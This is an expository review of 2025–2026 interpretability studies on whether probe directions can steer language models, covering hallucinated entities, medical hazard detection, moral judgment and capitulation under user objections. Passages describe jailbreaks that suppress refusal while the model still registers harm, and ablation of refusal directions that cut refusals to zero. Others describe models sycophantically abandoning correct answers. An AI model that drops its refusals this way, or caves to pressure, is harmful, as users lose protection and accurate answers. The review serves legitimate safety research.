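Adding a detector's direction may not make the model abstain, even when the detector perfectly separates real names from invented ones. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, using the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They wrote 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matched questions about real things. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about things that don't exist. Because those questions have no right answers, they can only test whether the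 model abstains, not whether an edit helps it find a right answer.

The team measured the cosine between the direction that detects fakes and the one that produces refusals. The cosine is the inner product of two vectors of length 1, and it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. To get a refusal direction, the team used the model's output weights, which contain, for each token, a vector that makes that token more likely. They averaged the vectors for words that often open a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot", and subtracted the average for words such as "Yes" and "The".

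They built one detection direction the same way, from cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and confident ones such as "Paris". It separated fakes from real things almost perfectly, but its cosine with the refusal direction was only 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Two unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

Different word lists could give a different angle, so the 0.12 is weak evidence of how far apart detection and refusal are in general. In the two lists the team chose, "I" is on the cautious side of both, while "It" is cautious in one and compliant in the other.

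A second detection direction avoids this problem. It is the difference between the average activations on fakes and on real things. It also separated the two perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, and its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06. But adding it to the activations made the model refuse less and invent more.

Adding the direction built from words did better, cutting invented answers from about 70% to 40% without causing any refusals on 50 real questions. But that direction was built to make words like "Unfortunately" more likely, so adding it could have changed the response without changing recognition.

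Galeone and colleagues also amplified an SAE feature for unrecognized names by up to 50 times, and the number of refusals didn't change. This seems to conflict with the near-total refusal that Ferrando and colleagues got from a similar feature in the same model. One likely reason is that the features are in different layers. The one that had no effect is in layer 22, too late to affect two of the heads that fetch facts about names, which are in layers 18 and 20.

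### Turning the detection direction toward refusal

Galeone and colleagues got better results by combining the two directions:

$$d_{\text{new}} = \cos 15^\circ \; d + \sin 15^\circ \; r_\perp$$

Here $d$ is the detection direction built from words, and $r_\perp$ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it, scaled to length 1. The resulting direction is still 97% aligned with $d$, but its cosine with the refusal direction rises from 0.12 to about 0.37. A push of strength 15 therefore moves the activations about 5.6 units toward refusal, up from 1.8.

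They tested the new direction on 115 further questions. Some of the fakes had obviously invented names, and others sounded plausible, such as the Treaty of Valmora. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Questions | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious fakes (30) | 12 refused | 22 refused |
| Plausible fakes (30) | 4 refused | 18 refused |
| Real, well known or obscure (45) | 45 correct | 44 correct |
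| Real, but with names that sound invented (10) | 6 correct | 6 correct |

The model refused 73% of the obvious fakes and 60% of the plausible ones, and it wrongly refused one of the 55 real questions, or 1.8%. That is a good tradeoff, although with only 55 questions the true rate of wrong refusals could be close to 10%. The edit did not help with the ten real questions in the last row. The model got four of them wrong before the edit and did no better afterward.

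It isn't clear that the detection direction contributes much to this result. In an earlier test on 20 fakes, the unedited model refused 12, and the edited model refused between 16 and 18 at every angle tested from 0 to 90 degrees. At 90 degrees the vector contains none of the detection direction, but the model still refused 16 fakes and answered all 20 real questions correctly. Since the vector was the same for every question, the model's own processing must have picked out the fakes, and the vector made it more likely to refuse them.

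### Why the angle does not predict control

One behavior in the same study was easy to control. When asked for JSON, a common data format, Gemma always wrapped its output in the markers used to display code. The team took the output vector for an opening brace, which is how plain JSON begins, and subtracted the output vector for the marker. Adding the resulting vector removed the markers on all 32 test questions and left the answers correct. None of 100 random directions had this effect. The same vector also worked as a detector, separating activations that led to the markers from those that didn't.

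An answer's format is a property of the response, so pushing the response toward a different format is enough to change it. An honest "I don't know" also has to match what the model knows, which varies from question to question.

Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detector and a known steering direction doesn't show in advance whether the detector can steer. In the format case, the cosine is 1 only because they used one vector for both detecting and steering. A format detector built from activations was nearly perpendicular to the vector that steered format, just as for fakes, even though format is easy to steer.

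The two directions that detected fakes had a cosine of just 0.11 with each other, so there isn't a single detection direction to measure. Llama 3.2 1B is another counterexample. Its detection and refusal directions had a cosine of 0.20, not much higher than Gemma's, but the unedited model refused every question about fakes in a small test.

The two behaviors did differ in how well the steering direction worked as a detector. Its AUROC was close to 1 for format and about 0.7 for fakes. Two behaviors are too few to establish a general rule, and using such a rule would require first finding a direction that steers.

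### Seven models without a correction

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested whether steering can produce right answers. They used 500 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, and seven models, from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they computed the difference between average activations on right and wrong answers. They added this difference at one layer, just before the first token of the answer, at three strengths in each direction. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model, strength and direction.

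The models' accuracies imply about 2,400 wrong answers in total, so this amounts to roughly 14,500 failed attempts. A refusal would also have counted as a failure, so the results don't conflict with those of Galeone and colleagues, who counted refusals as successes.

The probes weren't especially good detectors either. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in the tokens of its answer predicted errors better than the probe did. For Qwen2.5-7B, confidence had an AUROC of 0.752 and the probe 0.671. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the gap, though confidence did better by either set of figures. The abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, for Pythia-6.9B, but the figures in the table differ by only 0.101. For Qwen, the main text gives a gap of 0.087, and the table's figures differ by 0.081.

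Probes have one advantage over answer confidence for deciding when to abstain, because they can be read before the model writes anything. But the signal at that point was weak, with an AUROC of 0.63 for Qwen and 0.60 for Pythia-6.9B.

Roy and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure to correct anything. The direction might correlate with errors without causing them, or the edit might have been too limited, since it changed one layer at one position. A third possibility is that the models had no correct answers to give.

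The complete absence of corrections suggests that the edit was limited, because almost any disturbance should fix a few wrong answers by luck. Even removing an irrelevant direction fixed some programs in Tahimic and Cheng's experiment. Roy and colleagues also found no corrections when the models chose their tokens partly at random, which should have produced some right answers even without an edit. They don't report how often steering changed an answer at all, which would help show whether the edit was limited.

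Pushing harder along the same direction probably wouldn't have corrected many answers, though, because a single vector can't supply a different answer to each question. It could help when the model already ranks the right answer just below the wrong one, as may have happened when Inference-Time Intervention raised scores on questions about common misconceptions. The right answer is less likely to rank that high on trivia questions.

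### Whether the model had the right answer

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) examined how often a model gives a wrong answer even though the correct one is present internally. They gave eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters 500 factual questions each. When the first token of the correct answer wasn't ranked first, they checked whether it could be read from the middle layers. It counted as readable if it outscored a set of up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces for a question about a birthplace.

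The correct token passed in 23–42% of failures when the researchers applied the model's own output weights to the middle layers. A trained probe found it in 27–31%, but a control probe trained on random labels also passed in 10–15%, about the rate expected from guessing among nine options. This is good evidence that the answer was readable in a minority of failures. Another method might have found it in more of them.

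The researchers then used the correct token's own output direction to bring it to the top. With $u$ as that direction at length 1 and $h$ as the final activations, the edit is

$$h' = h + (T - u \cdot h)\,u$$

This edit sets the reading along $u$ to $T$, its median when the model answers correctly. The edit made the correct first token the model's top prediction in 83–92% of failures, compared with less than 1% for random edits of the same size.

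However, only 30–38% of the full answers were correct. A correct first token doesn't determine the rest of the answer, since "New" could lead to New York or New Orleans. When an answer was only one token long, the edit supplied the whole answer.

As with the subspace for arithmetic verdicts, the experimenter has to know the right answer in advance. Ruscio and Thompson say this isn't a method for correcting unknown errors. Its success also doesn't show that the model knew the answers, because in all eight models the edit worked somewhat less often on failures where the answer was readable than on matched failures where it wasn't.

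The results also help assess the third explanation for the seven-model study, that the models lacked the facts. One of the eight models was a version of Qwen2.5-7B, and the correct token was readable in 26–40% of its failures, depending on the method. The questions were different, but a similar model probably had the correct answer available for at least some of its errors on TriviaQA. Missing facts can explain why many of those errors resisted correction, especially in GPT-2 Small, which got only 13% of the questions right, but they are a poor explanation for a correction rate of exactly zero.

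The clearest evidence of stored facts comes from asking the same question in different formats. For each model, Ruscio and Thompson found between 18 and 45 cases in which one format produced the right answer and another didn't. They copied activations from the successful run into the failed one, about three-quarters of the way through the layers. The correct first token then ranked highest in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the activations came from a different question.

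In these cases the model had the fact, but whether it stated it depended on the format of the prompt. A user who doesn't know the answer can't perform the transfer, because it requires knowing which of the two runs was right. But the user can easily ask in several formats, and if the answers disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

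## When the model recognizes a problem and does not act on it

A model can represent a request as dangerous and still comply with it. In most of the experiments below, edits fix only a small share of these noticed cases, even though they should be the easiest to repair because the model already has the relevant information. This share is the factor $c$ in the reach formula $p \times r \times c$. It may be small because the model doesn't use the signal to choose its output, in which case the model needs retraining. Or the model may use the signal, but the researchers chose an edit that can't exploit it, in which case they only need a better edit.

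### Where a prompt encodes harmfulness and refusal

A chat model receives each request inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens between the user's last word and the start of the reply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, noticed that removing these tokens made models refuse harmful requests much less often. This suggested that the decision to refuse forms at these tokens, after the model has read the request. So they compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

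Harmfulness and refusal usually go together, so the informative cases are the model's mistakes. The team collected harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, and checked which other requests their activations resembled:

| Request | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but accepted | Closer to harmful requests | Closer to accepted requests |
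| Harmless, but refused | Closer to harmless requests | Closer to refused requests |

The model answered the requests in the first row even though its activations grouped them with other harmful requests. Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also barely changed their harmfulness signal.

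A model can also miss the harm in a request at one token and recognize it at another. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) found that when a jailbreak hides a prompt's harm from the model, the harmfulness signal can return while the model writes the harmful answer, usually too late to stop it.

### A question that separates recognition from refusal

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone aren't enough to tell whether an edit changed what the model recognized or only how it responded. The invented error message in Claude 3 Sonnet was ambiguous in the same way.

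To resolve this, the team designed a question for which the two edits should produce opposite answers. They appended "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to a harmless request, such as how to make a cake. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't.

| Edit | Harmless request alone | Harmless request with the question |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers | "No" |
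| Toward harmfulness | Refuses | Tends to say "Certainly" |
| Toward refusal | Refuses | Mostly still says "No" |

The harmfulness direction produced a refusal in one setting and an affirmative word in the other. A vector that only made refusal words more likely couldn't have produced both. The simplest explanation is that later layers processed the cake recipe as something dangerous, and the response depended on what the prompt asked for.

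The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker because "No" is a refusal word, so steering toward refusal would make it more likely whatever the model represented about the cake. With a harmful request such as making a bomb, the unedited model answered "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues report that steering toward refusal changed this to "No", which taken literally means that the request is harmless. In the comments on the LessWrong post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, they confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this test is just the rate of "No" answers. They also expected that if the model were not forced to choose between the two words, it would sometimes ignore the question and decline to answer.

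The refusal direction controls the wording of the response, but the test doesn't show that the model's underlying judgment stays the same. A more direct test would use neutral answer words, such as "red" and "blue", and swap their meanings in half of the prompts.

The two kinds of edit also separate less cleanly in some models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the test and found that the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama 3.1 8B it flipped 23% at first, but in a stricter test that matched its size to that of a random direction, it flipped none and pushed replies toward "safe".

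Removing refusal also gave mixed results. In OLMo-3-7B, ablating the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero and changed the moral judgment score by only 2 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of ablation was meant to change only the model's response, but it also cut accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to about 60%. Ablating random directions left accuracy at about 75%.

When a model recognizes a request as harmful but complies anyway, it lacks a reliable connection between recognizing harm and refusing. Strengthening recognition may produce a refusal without repairing that connection, but it also makes cake recipes look dangerous to the model. Pushing the model toward refusal changes the response directly, but it also pushes the model to refuse harmless requests.

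### Four attempts to catch missed medical hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 patient messages and case descriptions and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action, such as a drug interaction or a severe allergic reaction. Physicians had judged that 144 of them did. The model flagged 65 of these 144 hazards and 40 of the 256 benign cases. But a linear probe on its activations separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes nearly all the hazards but often fails to act on them.

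They tried four ways to turn this knowledge into warnings. The first used a different model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can set by hand. For Qwen, the second method trained an SAE on the middle layer and clamped the 20 features most associated with hazards. The other two methods were almost the same edit. Both subtracted the average activations on missed hazards from those on caught hazards and added the resulting vector at the last token, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23.

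| Edit | Missed hazards fixed | Caught hazards broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard SAE features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, random SAE features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22 vector, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22 vector, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
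| Qwen, layer 23 vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23 vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

In the Steerling experiment, the most successful of the main settings turned the hazard concepts off, which is the opposite of what should help, and turning off random concepts did slightly better. The hazard concepts were almost equally active on caught and missed hazards (0.053 against 0.051 on average), so they were unlikely to explain why the model missed some hazards.

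The SAE result is stranger, because clamping changed no outputs. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. That could be right, but the method also rebuilt the activations through an imperfect SAE, which should have changed at least a few answers. An edit that was far too small, or a coding error that kept it from reaching the model, would explain the unchanged outputs just as well.

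The SAE was also poor. The team trained its 16,384 features on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four tokens per feature, and an average of 1,455 features were active on each token. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active per token, out of at least a million. Of the 16,384 features, 3,695 had a significant association with hazards, so the 20 that the team clamped were unlikely to isolate anything specific. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a good SAE could do.

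The steering vectors did best. At strength 1, they were no better than a random vector, and even those changes may not come from steering, because the unedited answers seem to have been randomly sampled while the steered model always picked its most likely token. At strength 10, the layer 23 vector made the model catch 19 hazards it had missed and miss 4 it had caught. The team ran out of computing time before testing a random vector at that strength. At strength 5, the random vector broke more answers than it fixed, so the steering vector's direction probably mattered.

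However, the table doesn't include the 256 benign cases. A vector that made Qwen call everything a hazard would fix all 79 misses and lose none of the 65 catches. We would expect a moderate shift in the threshold to produce a result like the one reported, with 19 misses fixed and 4 catches lost, but it would also cause more false alarms among the benign cases. The researchers also built the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, so it might do worse on new ones.

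The scoring raises another doubt. A program searched each response for phrases such as "call your doctor", but it didn't count phrases Qwen often used, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list of phrases, the number of hazards caught before any edit rose to 105 of 144, so Qwen had in fact caught about half of the 79 hazards scored as missed. Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the comparison, because the same program scored the edited responses. But they also used the program to sort hazards into caught and missed when they built the vector. The vector may therefore partly encode a way of phrasing advice, and some of the 19 fixes may be warnings that Qwen was already giving in words the program didn't count.

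### Whether the model knew about the hazards

Physicians wrote 200 of the cases for the study, and the other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 benign cases, so a probe could do well just by recognizing whether a physician wrote the text.

For a detector with only two possible scores, the AUROC is the average of the share of positive cases that it scores high and the share of negative cases that it scores low. A detector that scored every physician-written case high and every real message low would reach

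$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{132}{144} + \frac{188}{256}\right) \approx 0.83$$

without reading anything about medicine. The mixture flatters Qwen's own answers too. On the same scale, they score 0.65 overall but only 0.57 on the physician-written cases and 0.58 on the real messages. This scale also gives a fairer measure of the gap between probe and model. Basu and colleagues put it at 53 percentage points by subtracting the share of hazards caught from the AUROC, which are different quantities.

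The paper doesn't report the probe's AUROC within each source, but the probe's overall accuracy shows that it must detect more than a case's source. At the best layer, it classified 96.25% of cases correctly, which leaves 15 errors in 400. Even if all 15 were among the 200 physician-written cases, it would have classified 185 of those correctly, compared with 132 for a detector that called them all hazards. The overall accuracy doesn't show whether the probe can pick out hazards among the real messages, because calling all of them benign would be right 94% of the time.

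The probe may still be detecting little more than vocabulary. It used an average over all the tokens of the message, and its AUROC was already 0.964 at the first layer, where the model has done almost no processing. Twenty-three layers later, the AUROC was only 0.018 higher. Messages about overdoses contain different words from messages about appointments, and any text classifier could learn the difference. The model encodes these words, but this doesn't mean that it represents the situation as dangerous.

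Since the probe made only 15 errors, it must have flagged at least 64 of the 79 hazards that Qwen supposedly missed. These count as noticed cases by the definitions used here, and the best vector fixed at most 19 of them. But a detector that works equally well before the model has processed the text is poor evidence that the model recognized the hazard. The harmful-request experiments are more convincing because they separate the harmfulness of a request from the model's response and show that an edit can change the model's verdict.

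### Errors on questions the model usually gets right

If a model answers a question correctly most of the time, its wrong answers to that question don't come from missing knowledge. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, used this to find such errors in Llama 3.1 8B, which answered each of 10,178 medical exam questions ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. If at least six of the ten answers were right, Liu labeled the wrong ones "overthinking", which names the pattern without claiming a cause. On a separate test set, taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points to 72.7%, so the model could answer some questions that it got wrong in a single attempt.

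The detector was fairly weak. It distinguished overthinking from other errors with an accuracy of 71.6%, when always guessing "other" would score 66.7%, and it caught only 34% of the overthinking errors. The abstract calls the 71.6% "balanced accuracy", but the balanced accuracy is 62.3%. A different probe, which distinguished overthinking errors from correct answers, did better, with an accuracy of up to 81.5%. The signal also appears late. At the end of the prompt, a probe for overthinking had a balanced accuracy of 54.4%, barely better than chance, so an edit at that point has very little signal to use.

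Liu tested 29 steering settings on up to 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. Steering did change the model's output. In the three conditions Liu examined in detail, between 38% and 56% of answers changed, and with the harmful vectors the model lost 2 to 3.6 times as many correct answers as it gained. The probe's confidence about a question was unrelated to whether steering helped on it. Steering only when a correctness probe gave a low reading didn't help either, because the probe was trained on finished answers and gave low readings on 93% of tokens while the model was still writing.

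To check the code, Liu steered the same model toward refusing borderline requests. Refusals rose from 4 to 9 out of 50, and steering the other way didn't increase them. This rules out faulty steering code as the explanation for a null result, which the triage study couldn't do for its SAE. But the refusal test used later layers and mostly larger steering strengths, so it doesn't show that the settings for the medical questions were good.

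Liu's explanation is *entanglement*, meaning that the error signal shares its direction with computation the model needs for answering. To measure it, Liu computed a vector $v$ from each kind of error toward correct answers, averaged these vectors to get a shared direction $\bar v$, and calculated how much of $v$ lies outside it:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\lVert v - \text{proj}_{\bar v}\, v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

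For overthinking, 0.119 of the vector's squared length lies outside the shared direction. Steering along the vector with strength 1.5 therefore moves the activations about 0.5 units in a direction specific to overthinking and 1.4 units in the shared direction. Steering along the shared direction alone cut accuracy by 12.1 points.

Liu contrasts this with the refusal direction, which can be steered and has a specificity of 0.999. That comparison is less informative than it seems, because the refusal vector wasn't part of the average, and almost any unrelated vector in a 4,096-dimensional space would also score close to 1. When Liu included refusal in the average, the scores were 0.851 for refusal and 0.335 for overthinking.

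Ablation gives better evidence. Removing the overthinking direction at one layer corrected 131 answers and broke 177, a net loss of 3.6 points. In a smaller test, ablating ten random directions changed accuracy by an average of +0.3 points, but the comparison isn't equal because ablating a random direction usually removes much less from the activations. Liu points out that the loss might come from entanglement or from the direction itself being part of correct reasoning. Either way, the model seems to use the direction, and a fixed vector can't change the errors without disturbing the right answers.

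A more flexible edit did a little better. Liu trained a small network $f$ to compute a different change for each set of activations:

$$h' = h + f(h)$$

Training moved the activations on overthinking errors toward the average for correct answers and penalized changes to activations already associated with correct answers. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.7%, with 140 answers corrected and 104 made wrong. The network used the same kind of labels as the fixed vectors, so the improvement suggests that the fixed vectors were part of the problem. This isn't strong evidence, because the unedited model's accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs and was 68.9% in one of Liu's prompting comparisons.

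### Comparing directions that detect with directions that steer

Researchers sometimes explain results like these by saying that models read and write a concept along different directions. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, make this argument about steering a model's values. They used questions about climate change and studied four values, including social justice and factual accuracy. For each value, they trained a probe to detect whether a question involved it. They then computed a steering vector by subtracting the activations under a neutral prompt from those under a prompt that gave the model a persona with that value. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosines between the probe directions and the steering vectors were only 0.01 to 0.09, and the team describes the probe directions as "causally inert".

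Their own results don't support that description. They steered a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, and had another model judge which responses emphasized each value more. They scored each method by how often steering increased emphasis on the intended value, minus how often it increased emphasis on the other three. The probe directions scored 5.8% and the ordinary steering vectors 5.9%.

A more ordinary explanation for the low cosines is that the directions represent different things. One separates questions by topic, and the other separates ways of answering the same question. A question about where to build a power plant may involve social justice whether or not the answer mentions it. Two directions can both affect the response even when they are nearly perpendicular.

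Pan and colleagues got a much larger improvement by fixing a problem in the edit. The steering vectors for the four values overlapped heavily, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.85 in the larger model, so pushing toward one value pushed toward all of them. If $G$ is the table of inner products between the vectors and $w$ lists how much emphasis the user wants on each value, the corrected strengths are

$$\alpha = G^{-1} w$$

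Suppose two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Adding the first moves the activations by 1 along the first and 0.8 along the second. Adding 2.78 times the first and subtracting 2.22 times the second moves them by 1 along the first and 0 along the second. Correcting for overlap in this way raised the score from 5.9% to 14.0%, mostly by reducing emphasis on the other values. The model's weights and the original vectors were the same in both tests, so the first test missed much of the available control because it combined the vectors poorly. Asking for the value in the prompt scored 16.9%, which wasn't significantly different from 14.0%.

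A study of how models respond to disagreement comes closer to showing that a better detector makes a better edit. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked models trivia questions and then objected to their answers, for example with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Sometimes a model gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. For questions where this happened after some objections and not others, they subtracted the average activations before the model held firm from those before it gave in. In three models, they then ablated this direction at every layer and tested on new questions:

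| Model | Detector's AUROC | Correct answers abandoned for wrong ones, without the edit | Change after ablation, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the direction with the best detector clearly changed the behavior, reducing it by about a quarter. The direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B had scored above its shuffled-label threshold at detecting capitulation, so a researcher testing only for statistical significance would have reported it as a finding. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality, rather than its statistical significance, predicts whether the model uses its direction.

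Three models are not enough to establish that rule. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a reduction as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B, so only the Llama result clearly differs. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-14B, had an AUROC of 0.720, but the researchers didn't run the ablation on it, to stay within their spending limit. They used the weak direction in the smaller model as a control, rather than a random direction in Qwen2.5-7B. Each question also came with only one objection of each type, so the direction may partly detect whether the user sounded upset or cited an expert.

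A high AUROC does not always mean that steering will work. Galeone and colleagues' detector identified invented names perfectly, but steering with it made hallucinations worse. One difference is that Aamir and Bin Adil built their direction from the model's behavior on the same question, whereas the detector of invented names was built from a property of the questions. Aamir and Bin Adil's direction separates giving in from holding firm, so it is already close to the response that the edit has to change.

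The capitulation test also includes only questions that the model first answered correctly, so keeping its answer is always right, which wouldn't be true in most uses. When Qwen2.5-7B's first answer was wrong, an objection led it to the right answer 19.4% of the time. If ablation makes the model less likely to change its answers in general, it could prevent those corrections too, and the published ablation results don't cover them.

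### How to tell an unused signal from a badly chosen edit

Before asking why an edit failed, it makes sense to check that the detector is detecting something the model has computed. The triage probe did nearly as well at the first layer as at its best one, so its failure to produce a good edit is weak evidence about whether the model fails to use information it has computed. It also helps to compare cases from the same source, or different attempts at the same question, as the capitulation study did.

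After that, the pattern of results can narrow down the explanation:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The edit changes no outputs, and neither do random edits | The edit is too small or never reached the model |
| Removing the signal at every layer leaves the decision unchanged | The decision doesn't use the signal |
| Removing the signal does harm, but adding it doesn't help | The model uses the signal, and the edit is too crude |
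| A different edit with the same labels works | The original edit was a bad choice |

The second row requires a probe to confirm that the signal is gone, because a model may keep another copy in a different direction. The last row also requires a control, because a flexible edit can learn a task from its labels. Researchers should train the same edit on shuffled labels and check that it does worse.

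Swapping activations between two runs is often more informative than adding a vector, because the model produced the swapped activations itself. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether refusals depend on a model's representation of right and wrong by using 42 pairs of similar requests that led OLMo-3 to opposite moral judgments. The full swap copied activations from one request in each pair to the other. A partial swap copied only the part of those activations in a subspace of 16 directions for moral content. The partial swap reproduced 66% of the full swap's effect on the model's moral judgment, but only 24% of its effect on refusal.

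A model can therefore use the same information for one decision and make little use of it for another. If the measurements are right, adding moral content to OLMo-3's activations would change its moral judgments much more than its refusals. The sample is small, however, and the study's confidence interval for this difference includes zero. The result also doesn't hold for Llama 3.1 8B, where a similar swap reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, so that model's refusals seem to depend on moral content.

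OLMo-3's refusals are weakly connected to its moral judgments, so making them follow those judgments would require strengthening the connection. A steering vector can't do this because it changes the activations but not how later layers process them. Fine-tuning can change those layers, and Chua and colleagues used it to link recognition of harm to refusal.

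## Using a detector to trigger checks or to train the model

A constant edit pushes every answer the same way, which is why it damages correct ones. A detector can instead decide which answers get extra treatment. What the treatment can achieve depends mostly on how much information it brings in from outside the model:

| Response to an alarm | Outside information | Errors in flagged answers | Errors in unflagged answers |
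|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | None | Removed, but not replaced | Unchanged |
| Steer the model | None | Sometimes fixed | Unchanged |
| Ask the model to re-examine the answer | None | Fixed if the model has the right answer | Unchanged |
| Look the claim up | Documents | Can be fixed even if the model never had the fact | Unchanged |
| Retrain the model | Labels from people, tests or searches | Less common in future | Can improve or get worse |

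Only retraining can affect answers in which the detector flags nothing, because it changes the model's weights and so potentially everything the model writes. Within a long answer, though, acting on one flagged claim can also change what the model writes next, including errors the detector would have missed.

### Withholding, steering and re-examining

Liu's medical study gives a small example of withholding answers. Besides the probe for overthinking, Liu trained one to predict whether a finished answer was right. On 1,273 test questions its AUROC was 0.610, not far above chance. Withholding the 40% of answers that the probe rated lowest raised accuracy from 66.8% on all the questions to 72.3% on the rest. The model would withhold 298 right answers and 211 wrong ones, and still give 552 right answers and 212 wrong ones.

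Half of the errors still reach the user, who loses more right answers than wrong ones. The trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a right one does good, which is quite plausible in medicine.

Other signals did better than the probe but had drawbacks. Agreement among ten sampled answers predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.804 but took ten times as much compute. The model's stated confidence scored 0.635, but asking for it lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. The best of five uncertainty measures that need little compute scored 0.569.

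Steering every answer toward abstention is a poor substitute for withholding selected ones. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steering turned errors the model was unsure about into abstentions fairly easily, even with a random vector. Confident errors started to become abstentions only when correct answers did too. At one steering strength, a Llama model abstained on 40 percentage points more of its confident errors and 33 points more of its correct answers.

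Steering only when the detector fires should at least protect the correct answers it doesn't flag. In Yu and colleagues' code experiments, this worked better than steering everywhere. In Liu's medical test, applying a vector at every token lowered accuracy by 8 points, while the best probe-triggered versions left it unchanged. Even with a strict threshold, the probe triggered steering on 61% of tokens, so the method was closer to a weaker constant edit than to a targeted one.

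Re-examining an answer gives the model more computation but no new facts. When Liu asked the model to criticize and revise its own answers, it fixed 133 and broke 208. No detector chose which answers to review, so most of them were already right. Judging from the published accuracy, the model fixed about 34% of the wrong answers and broke about 24% of the right ones. At those rates, review fixes as many answers as it breaks when 41% of the answers reviewed are wrong. Of the answers that the correctness probe rated lowest, 41% were wrong, so reviewing only those would stop the net loss but probably not produce a gain.

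A detector can also choose between several attempts at a question. Picking whichever of ten answers the probe scored highest gave 70.7% accuracy, compared with 72.7% for taking the most common answer. At least one of the ten was right on 94.2% of questions, although some of those would be lucky guesses because the questions were multiple-choice.

### Looking claims up

A search can supply a fact that the model lacks, but it costs money. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that make it easy to estimate how much a detector saves. The team, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied long factual answers by Google's chat model Gemma-3-12B-IT. The answers averaged about 64 checkable claims each, of which 17.5 were false. The team's probes flagged about 12 claims per answer, and nearly 11 of those were false.

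They put the price of web searches at $35 per thousand. If each claim needs one search, checking every claim costs about $2.20 per answer, and checking only flagged claims costs about 42 cents, a fifth as much. The cheaper option would cover 62% of the false claims. The other 6.6 false claims per answer would go unchecked, however good the search engine is.

Prasad and colleagues suggest a related arrangement for future work, in which a checker that uses more resources takes over when the probe is unsure. Their current system uses searches to produce labels in advance, then trains the model without further searches.

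### How *Features as Rewards* trains the model

The team started with LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts that ask for detailed answers on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemma wrote several answers to each prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out about 5 million claims from these answers and checked them with web searches. It found support for 65% of the claims and labeled 23% unsupported. For the rest, it had too little information or its two checks disagreed.

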